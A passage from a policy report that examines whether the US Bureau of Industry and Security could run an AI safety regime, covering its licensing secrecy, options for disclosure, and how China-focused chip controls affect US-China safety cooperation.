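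The case for keeping BIS is that it already has powers a new regulator would initially lack. BIS can control a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia, attach conditions to its licence, blacklist its buyer and send agents to investigate. It also has working relationships with customs officers and foreign governments, although staff losses have weakened these relationships. Companies already employ people who know its forms and rules. If Congress gave these powers to a new agency, smugglers would benefit from the confusion while it hired staff and wrote its regulations.

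BIS has experience with treaties as well. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it collects declarations from American chemical companies and accompanies international inspectors to their plants. An AI agreement would need much the same procedures to let foreign inspectors into American data centres without exposing the owners' secrets. BIS also restricts some products sold at home. Its rule on connected vehicles bans certain Chinese and Russian software in American passenger cars from the 2027 model year, and Kessler says several car companies have already decided to remove such technology. But that rule depends on a foreign threat, so it offers no legal basis for regulating a model that Americans train for themselves.

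It would probably be most practical for an independent regulator to test models and set safety conditions, while BIS tracked chips and their buyers and blocked exports to companies that broke the conditions. The Commerce Secretary might still want to approve a profitable sale to a developer that had failed its tests. Congress could prevent this by requiring BIS to refuse licences to any company the regulator had found in breach, until the regulator withdrew its finding. To cover American developers buying chips at home, Congress would also have to create a power to block domestic sales, which BIS doesn't have.

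## Secret licensing decisions and the openness a safety regime needs

BIS publishes its rules but keeps most of its licensing decisions secret. Outsiders usually can't find out who applied for a licence, what conditions BIS attached or why it refused an application. A safety regime would need to be more open, because companies have to know what conditions they must meet and other governments are unlikely to trust results they can't check.

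### The confidentiality clause

ECRA's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to withhold from the public the information it receives through licence applications, investigations, reporting duties and its other work under the Act, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The clause covers licences as well as applications, so any licence conditions are secret too. It also covers information connected with international agreements. If BIS carried out a safety agreement under ECRA, the clause would therefore apply to the inspection results.

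The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts records that another statute makes secret. Federal appeals courts have accepted ECRA's clause or its predecessor as such a statute since at least 1987, according to the Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a research group had asked the Commerce Department for applications to export dual-use goods. The department gave it totals but withheld much of the detail, and the court upheld that decision.

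Even a company on the Entity List may not be able to see the evidence against it. BIS listed the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC in December 2022, and the company's law firm later requested the proposal behind the listing. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all, then released 141 in full or in part. In October 2025 a judge ruled that BIS had taken "too expansive a view" of the confidentiality clause and had not explained how disclosure would harm national security, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). After BIS gave a fuller explanation, the court accepted in April 2026 that the documents could reveal intelligence targets and enforcement priorities, and let BIS withhold the rest (FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026)).

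### Private letters and limited review

BIS doesn't publish its is-informed letters, although Just Security notes that they often come before public restrictions. A company that receives one knows its obligations, but its competitors may not know that the government has changed policy. After the unpublished letter to Anthropic, for example, other developers had no official standard to compare their own models with.

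BIS also uses its exemption from public consultation to change its published rules at short notice. The suspension of its restrictions on affiliates of listed companies was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published that day, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. ECRA does require advance notice of changes to the export regulations, but only to two congressional committees. This requirement probably doesn't cover a letter to a single company, because such a letter doesn't amend the regulations.

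Companies have little chance of overturning BIS decisions in court, because ECRA excludes most of the Commerce Department's export control work from the usual law on judicial review. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, sued after the department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, which the company denied. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. Katsas (2022), writing for the court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt. Under the ruling, a company must show that the department plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear prohibition in the statute, not just that it made an ordinary mistake of law or fact.

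The judges also doubted that they could use this kind of review when an agency breaks its own regulations. Under a safety regime, a developer might therefore meet every published standard and still have no remedy in court if BIS refused it a licence. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, another appeals court went further and held that Congress had made the department's work under ECRA effectively unreviewable.

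Constitutional claims are still possible but rarely succeed. FedEx, for example, challenged fines for carrying packages that contained restricted goods, arguing that it couldn't police the contents of every package. It lost at trial and on appeal (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

### The case for secrecy

Licence applications contain commercial secrets. A chip company has to name its customer and state the quantity and value of the order, details that would help a rival bid for the same business. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected it to publish their answers.

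Protecting intelligence sources and methods is a stronger reason for secrecy. If BIS learned of a front company from an intercepted message, publishing the evidence could show the company how the United States had found it. Smugglers could also use published inspection details to learn which ports and resellers BIS seldom checks.

These reasons justify hiding some of the evidence, but not the standard BIS applies or its entire decision. Moloney (2025) accepts that Entity List decisions protect national security but criticises their lack of transparency, long delays and limited court review.

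A safety regime would also depend less on secret intelligence than chip controls do. If a model failed a test or an inspector found an unlocked server room, regulators could usually show the company the evidence without exposing a spy. They would still need to protect informants and any intelligence that led them to an undeclared data centre.

### What Congress receives

Congress has better access than the public. The chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can ask for any licensing record, and BIS has to provide it.

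Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 August 2025, added a yearly report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It covers buyers in arms-embargoed countries that are also on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users. For each application, BIS must report:

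- the applicant, the buyer and the buyer's location
- the item and its estimated value
- the date of the application and the decision

BIS must also report the date, place and result of each check on how buyers are using their goods. Everything except the overall statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and BIS must leave out anything that could jeopardise an investigation. The law doesn't require BIS to report its reasons for a decision or the conditions on a licence. The report also doesn't cover sales to places like Malaysia, even though BIS considers Malaysia a diversion risk.

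Congress could already request all of this information, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, so the main change is that BIS must now provide it every year without being asked. Exporters worried about leaks. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) warned that a company could sue over a leak, but only after its reputation had suffered.

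The first yearly report was due in August 2026, and it isn't publicly clear whether BIS delivered it. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a large set of licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) doesn't describe the records as the yearly report.

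The records show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The yearly report uses two other lists, so it wouldn't have to include a company that appears only on the Pentagon's. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They therefore don't show how many chips reached China.

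The release gave the public a much better picture of BIS policy, but it depended on one politician's decision. ECRA prohibits committees and their members from disclosing confidential submissions unless the full committee finds that withholding them is against the national interest. The announcement cites Mast's authority under ECRA but mentions no such finding. A safety regime would need regular disclosure that doesn't depend on whether a committee chairman wants to embarrass or protect the administration.

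### Who needs to know what

#### Published standards

Developers and data-centre operators need to know the rules before they spend billions of dollars on chips, and other governments need to know them to write matching laws. Without published standards, companies can't plan to comply, and nobody outside the regulator can tell whether it treats them alike.

BIS already publishes clear rules for hardware. A seller can calculate a chip's TPP, look up the destination and read the policy for reviewing applications. A safety regime could likewise publish its security requirements and the dangerous abilities it tests for. It should probably keep the exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass without making it safer.

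#### Reasons for the applicant

An applicant needs to know which condition it failed and how to fix the problem. Otherwise the regime would work like a denial regime, even for a company willing to comply.

ECRA already requires "transparency to applicants" about the progress of an application and the reason for a refusal, a provision quoted in Congress' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). Under its regulations, BIS normally tells an applicant that it intends to refuse, explains why as far as national security allows, and suggests changes that might lead to approval. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

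In practice, applicants often struggle to get information. Exporters told CSIS that they knew little about long-pending applications, and several had hired law firms to learn what BIS used to share routinely. The survey was small, but its findings suggest that a safety regime would need both a legal duty to answer applicants and enough staff to do so.

#### Results for other member states

A government that restricts its own AI companies needs evidence that other members are doing the same. Japan, for example, would want to know whether American regulators had tested a new model and what they had required the developer to fix. If the United States kept the results secret, Japan might suspect it of enforcing the rules loosely on American companies, and might then relax enforcement on Japanese ones.

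The confidentiality clause restricts public disclosure but doesn't expressly forbid BIS from sharing information privately with a foreign government. But ECRA's duties to share information apply only among American agencies, so a foreign government may get little help, as Singapore said happened in the Megaspeed inquiry. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a modest precedent because its members notify one another when they refuse licences for certain goods on the common list. Members of a safety regime would have to share information about approvals too, because an undeserved approval could be more dangerous than a refusal.

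#### Results for the public

The public bears much of the risk from a dangerous model but has no inspectors of its own, so voters and journalists need enough information to notice if a regulator never refuses a powerful company. Independent researchers may also spot mistakes in the regulator's testing methods. If all results were secret, people might not be able to tell a weak regulator from a strict one until something went wrong.

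The public needs less detail than the applicant does. The regulator could publish a summary of which model it tested, which dangers it looked for and whether the model passed, without explaining how to misuse the model.

### Nuclear inspectors and money-laundering reviews

The IAEA keeps secret most of what its inspectors learn. Its standard agreement with states requires it to protect commercial secrets and generally prevents it from publishing information about a state's plants. The agency tells each state the results of inspections there and gives its 35-member Board of Governors a confidential yearly report on all states. But it publishes a statement of its overall conclusions, including whether it found any sign that states had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the breach to all IAEA members and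 to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

This suits AI data centres in one respect, because companies are more likely to admit inspectors who can't publish their designs. But other states accept the IAEA's conclusions partly because its inspectors come from many countries and answer to an international board. BIS answers to the American government, so foreign governments would have less reason to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

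The Financial Action Task Force publishes much more, including its 40 recommendations and its assessment method. It sends experts from other countries to review how well a government follows the recommendations. The government can comment on drafts before the members discuss and adopt the report. The published report rates the country on each recommendation and on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice. Three times a year, the organisation also names countries with serious weaknesses and describes what they still have to do.

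The Financial Action Task Force can publish its reviews because it assesses governments rather than individual banks, and can leave confidential details about companies and police cases out of its reports. A safety regime could publish similar reviews of national AI regulators, stating how often they inspected data centres and what they did about failures. Publication would put pressure on lax governments, though it would also encourage them to lobby for better ratings.

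### A refusal over poor security

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell 5,000 H100s to a data centre near Jakarta. BIS, which can inspect a site before deciding on a licence, finds that contractors enter the server halls unescorted and administrators share passwords. A thief could copy the weights of any model running there, so BIS refuses the licence. If a safety regime made the same finding, what each audience learned would depend on which model of disclosure it followed:

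| Audience | Present American practice | Nuclear safeguards model | Financial Action Task Force model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The refusal and the reasons BIS is willing to give | Whether Indonesia remains eligible for chips | Indonesia's published ratings |
| Data-centre operator | What the manufacturer passes on | The findings, through its own government | What its own regulator tells it |
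| Indonesian government | Only what BIS chooses to share | The inspection results | A draft review of its regulator, with a chance to comment |
| Other governments | Only what BIS chooses to share | A conclusion about Indonesia, with more detail for board members | The full review of Indonesia's regulator |
| Public | One more refusal in the yearly total | A general conclusion about Indonesia | The same published review |

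Under present practice, the manufacturer receives the reasons because it applied for the licence, but the operator has to fix the problem. The manufacturer might tell the operator only that the sale has fallen through. Indonesia's regulator and any foreign developer already storing its weights at the site might never learn that it was insecure. The yearly report to Congress wouldn't include the case, because Indonesia isn't under an American arms embargo.

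Neither of the other models is enough on its own. Under the nuclear model, Indonesia would get the findings, but the public would learn little about how well the country's regulator works. A review in the style of the Financial Action Task Force might expose a weak regulator, but it wouldn't necessarily identify this data centre. A safety regime could combine the two by sending the inspection findings to the operator and its government, warning affected developers privately, and publishing a review of the regulator. It could name the site publicly once the operator had fixed the problem, since naming it earlier would help thieves find a vulnerable site.

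### Which secrets a safety regime could keep

A safety regime could keep trade secrets, model designs, informants' names and unfixed security flaws confidential. It could also delay publishing details of investigations that suspects don't know about. This secrecy wouldn't stop companies from learning the rules or other governments from judging whether a regulator enforced them.

Secret standards and exemptions would undermine the regime. So would refusing applicants without giving reasons they could act on, or letting only the licensing government see the results. Urgent orders are harder to handle openly because a regulator may need to act before it can safely describe the danger. It could issue them privately, provided they expired after, say, 30 days unless it published a summary of its reasons.

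The Secretary of Commerce could start publishing more without a new law, since ECRA allows disclosure in the national interest. But a Secretary could release only favourable results, and a successor could stop releasing any. Congress would have to require publication and let companies appeal to a court or tribunal outside the Commerce Department. That court or tribunal could examine any secret intelligence in private.

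## Whether the national-security framing undermines safety cooperation

The United States designed its chip controls to hold China back. A global safety regime would need China to join, accept limits and let foreigners check that it was keeping to them. Critics of the controls say the first policy makes the second much harder to achieve, and their argument has four steps:

1. A global safety regime needs China, which builds the most capable models outside the United States and releases many of them for anyone to download.
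2. American chip controls single China out.
3. When people defend those controls in the language of AI safety, that language looks like a cover for containment.
4. Chinese officials and researchers therefore discount safety proposals that come with controls attached.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the national-security framing undermines safety cooperation. It traces the controls to researchers who wanted to limit access to computing hardware so that nobody could misuse advanced AI, but whose focus narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. It argues that no safety rules can be acceptable worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies help write them. It also warns that if each side believes the first to build human-level AI will dominate the other, one may be tempted to attack the other's data centres.

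Some regimes need China's cooperation more than others. A joint halt clearly needs it, because Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A rule for testing the first model with a new dangerous ability could achieve a good deal without China, because American companies have built every frontier model since 2023.

The essay goes too far in claiming that the companies building China's best models have little or no connection to the military. The Pentagon has designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. But even if that designation is right, it doesn't answer the objection that controls aimed at China make cooperation harder.

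### Qian and her critic

Zilan Qian made a narrower argument in a post, "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a published reply, she thinks Americans who equate export controls with AI safety set back safety work in China and elsewhere. She describes AI researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese colleagues would support it. She explains this with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

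The reply accepts that such researchers are naive. In its account, they reason that everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, that the spread of advanced AI makes one more likely, and that export controls slow that spread, so everyone should support the controls. Their mistake is to ignore who keeps the chips. Controls create winners and losers, and a scientist in Beijing can agree that few people should control very powerful AI without agreeing that those people should be American. The reply concludes that controls do reduce risk, but that Americans shouldn't expect foreigners to endorse them.

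These two positions are more compatible than their titles suggest. Qian is mostly concerned with how Chinese listeners react to the label, while her critic is mostly concerned with how the policy affects the risk. A control could lower the risk and still make Chinese researchers distrust the people who praise it. For a safety regime, the important question is whether the time gained by slowing Chinese developers outweighs the cooperation lost.

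According to the reply, countries can control chips and still cooperate on AI safety, just as they can block the spread of nuclear weapons and still cooperate on reactor safety. On that basis, it ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second, and engagement alone last. The analogy is weakest for controls alone, because states that gave up nuclear weapons got help with nuclear power in return, whereas China has had no comparable offer on AI.

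The reply also concedes that stopping Chinese companies from building frontier models unnecessarily hampers engagement, because current models seem well below the level of danger that would justify stopping them. That judgement is harder to defend now that Anthropic's Mythos has found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The reply suggests instead selling China no chips but giving its companies broad access to rented compute, with monitoring for dangerous work. This has a real safety advantage, because an operator can cut off a customer's access to rented compute, whereas chips can't be recalled once sold. In November 2026 Washington moved the other way, restricting large rentals while still letting Chinese companies apply to buy H200s.

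Dropping the safety label might also help less in Chinese than in English. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a paper on AI safety and an American notice about national security may both use it in translation.

### What Beijing says about controls and about safety

China officially opposes the controls but supports cooperation on AI safety, as its statements over a few days in November 2026 illustrate. On 16 November, BIS announced its rule on rented compute. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said that the United States had repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*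 (2026). On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

Both ministries complained about the national-security justification, which is the one BIS gives, and neither accused Washington of misusing AI safety. This is some evidence against the third step of the critics' argument, at least for official statements.

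Chinese commentators have been more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the presidents' September summit, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more controls whatever the talks produced. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University, wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Americans increasingly saw AI competition as a matter of national security and less as one of innovation. But more than three years after the first chip controls, Fudan CGAIG (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

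Xi's calls for cooperation appeal to developing countries, and China gives up little by making them while Trump opposes regulation anyway. In Shenzhen, Xi didn't offer to limit training or admit inspectors, so his words are weak evidence of what China would accept.

### Official exchanges since 2023

If controls made cooperation impossible, one would expect official contact to stop when Washington tightened them. It has continued through several rounds:

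| Period | American action on chips | US-China exchange on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened the 2022 controls | Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Kept the controls in force | Officials met in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| January–May 2026 | Began reviewing H200 sales case by case | Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue |
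| September 2026 | Kept the controls in force | The governments held a first round and agreed on a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Restricted rented compute | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen |

The Geneva meeting went badly. The Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The choice of delegates contributed to that drift, and the chip controls may have too. The nuclear statement six months later was more successful, although it required very little of either country. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

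Formal talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to resume them (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The gap coincided with a new American administration and a tariff war, so it would be wrong to blame chip controls alone. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

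Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions no military agreement, only Xi's call for human control over AI in general.

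None of these exchanges limits what either country may train or lets one inspect the other. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

The record therefore disproves the strongest version of the fourth step, that China won't discuss safety while the controls last. It can't settle whether China would accept binding limits, because neither side has publicly offered the other any. It also can't show what would have happened without controls, because they have been in force throughout. The kind of damage Qian worries about, such as a Chinese researcher quietly declining an American invitation, leaves no public trace.

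#### Refusals from the American side

In 2026 the most open resistance to joint limits came from Washington. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and shouldn't combine its AI efforts with China's (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Chinese distrust may be a serious obstacle, but US opposition would currently block an agreement before that distrust was tested.

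American institutions have also left China out of practical safety work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to develop common testing methods, didn't include China. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 organisations in 15 countries so they could find and fix flaws in their software. None was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

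That refusal is the clearest example of rivalry preventing a safety measure. If Chinese hospitals and power companies can't find the flaws in their own software, criminals may find them first. But a model that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers, and Anthropic couldn't have controlled how the Chinese state used it. Security concerns would have made such help difficult even if the United States had never restricted chips.

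### Safety work in China under the controls

Chinese safety work has continued too. In February 2025, China introduced a network of safety organisations at an international AI summit in Paris. The Cairo Review's author, who was present, credits the network with advanced work on testing models. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, two of the Chinese scientists who have spoken most about AI risks, head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, studies the risks and promotes good practice among developers.

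China's mandatory review of public chatbots also gives companies practice with procedures that a safety regime could use. Lawfare reports that companies must document where their training data came from, pass tests that cover 31 listed risks, and file an emergency plan for unacceptable answers. Much of this is censorship, but the same procedures could be applied to other dangers.

This counts against the idea that the controls have discredited safety itself in China. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, since a laboratory can test its models carefully and share nothing with foreigners. There may also be an obstacle unrelated to chips. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, says Chinese developers are less concerned than Americans about when human-level AI will arrive and more concerned about practical applications (The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*). A developer who doesn't expect superintelligence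 soon has less reason to accept a strict limit on training, whoever proposes it.

### The leverage argument

Some supporters of the controls think the controls make an agreement more likely. A country that is losing a race has more to gain from limiting it, because limits stop the leader from pulling further ahead. If the leader also controls something the other country needs, it can offer that in return.

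Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but says this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as favouring agreements that would limit China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, suggests that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could become a model for AI within two or three years.

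An offer of chips works as leverage only if China believes it. In simplified form, Beijing would accept inspections in return for chips if:

chance that Washington keeps its word × value of the chips > cost of the inspections

China's losses from joining the regime would include exposed secrets and less freedom to train AI models. If Beijing thought it had only a one-in-four chance of receiving chips in return, the chips would have to be worth more than four times those losses. If it thought Washington would keep the controls whatever China did, no promised quantity of chips would persuade it to join.

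Beijing has reason to think that meeting safety conditions is unlikely to get the chip controls lifted. A Chinese company that passed every safety inspection would still be training advanced models on American chips, which the November 2026 rule is meant to hinder. Congress is also close to banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, and a president couldn't credibly offer to allow sales that the law forbids. Congress could avoid this problem by stating in the law which safety conditions would end the ban.

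Washington has also eased controls for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 Trump dropped the ban on Nvidia's H20 after personal lobbying by the company's chief executive, according to Phenomenal World (2025), and reportedly as part of a deal over critical minerals. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that negotiating controls in trade deals threatens their long-term credibility. Beijing can infer that it can get chips by restricting minerals or waiting for Nvidia to lobby, both of which are easier than admitting inspectors.

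Beijing also values the chips less than it once did, because it wants to rely on Chinese ones. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200, although he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

Trump's comment about leading shows another problem with the leverage argument. A larger American lead gives China more reason to want limits but gives Washington less reason to accept them. A large lead would produce an agreement only if American leaders feared their own companies' models enough to slow them down.

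MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of bargaining. They want regular technical exchanges in which each country adopts good ideas for its own reasons, with export controls off the agenda. They oppose offering China better chips in return for restrictions on its downloadable models. Their approach is more likely to produce results soon, especially on testing methods, but it rules out the exchange that conditional access depends on.

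### Whether control and engagement can be kept apart

The reply to Qian is that the US government and RAND, a research organisation that advises it, can work on controls while groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Concordia handle engagement. Chinese scientists who distrust Washington may still trust an organisation that has nothing to do with the controls. Some engagement on developers' safety frameworks has succeeded this way, according to the reply, which gives no details.

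Governments have kept safety talks and chip controls much less separate. The first round of the new AI dialogue took place within US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue, and BIS says his department helped write the November rule on rented compute. Within nine days, he promoted safety talks, the administration announced the rule, and the presidents met. China protested but didn't cancel the meeting, so talks don't seem to require keeping the two apart.

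A binding agreement would have to bring safety evaluators and the American government together anyway. METR could help design the tests, but only the government can promise chips to a laboratory that passes them.

Even arguments for safety talks can arouse suspicion when they appeal to national security. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defended safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptical senators, but it would probably make Chinese engineers who read it before a meeting say less.

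### The support that security brings

Export controls have won votes that safety rules haven't. The Chip Security Act and the measure to reward people who report chip smuggling each passed a vote without opposition, and the administration wants to nearly double BIS's budget. Congress has passed none of the three main bills to regulate frontier developers.

Governments enforce rules faster when the rationale is national security, as the June order against Anthropic showed. If supporters of a safety regime refused any help from people who worry about China, they would lose the tracking technology, trained investigators and much of the money the regime would need.

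But congressional support for tracking chips abroad may not extend to rules for American companies. Tracking chips in Malaysia places little burden on voters at home, while registering data centres in Texas would burden some of the country's richest companies and weaken the claim that the policy is about beating China.

The word "security" covers both the fear that China will gain an advantage and the fear that someone, of any nationality, will use a model to attack a bank or make a biological weapon. The second fear has already led the administration to review American developers' new models before release.

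China can share that second fear without helping the United States stay ahead. In May Bessent said the talks aimed to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", and after the September summit China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to work together against misuse (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). This shared fear is a better starting point than asking Chinese officials to approve of the controls. But American officials can also use the same danger to argue for racing. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks.

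### How a control on China could come to bind its author

The United States could keep its present controls through most of the change, which would probably have to happen in this order:

1. **Congress puts duties on American developers.** Until it does, American negotiators would be asking China to accept inspections that their own companies can refuse. This step doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, and it would be useful even if China never joined.
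2. **BIS separates its purposes.** It would state which restrictions concern weapons and military users, and would therefore stay, and which a civilian laboratory could escape by meeting safety conditions. Without this list, China can't know what cooperation would gain it.
3. **The two governments make their existing channel work.** They would agree on what counts as a serious incident, name the people who answer alerts, and compare testing methods. A few honest warnings would be better evidence of good faith than another summit statement.
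4. **Each side inspects one site.** They could start with 10,000 H200s in each country. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would need almost ten months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so monthly visits should give inspectors several chances to notice one.
5. **Congress lets chip sales expand with verified compliance.** The law would restore the controls if China broke the terms, and would give China a matching right to suspend inspections if the United States did.

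The fourth step is less radical than it sounds, because several Chinese internet companies have already obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and the published licence terms didn't require them to let foreign inspectors monitor their training. The new element would be Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. Congress and the site's owner would both find that hard to accept, but without it the rule would still bind only China.

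If Washington lifted the controls before securing inspections, it would have little left to offer in exchange for them. Demanding inspections before regulating its own companies would damage trust by confirming Chinese commentators' suspicions.

The White House is unlikely to take the first step because Trump opposes regulation, but Congress has bills that could accomplish it. The third step needs no new law. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least decide who answers the incident channel.
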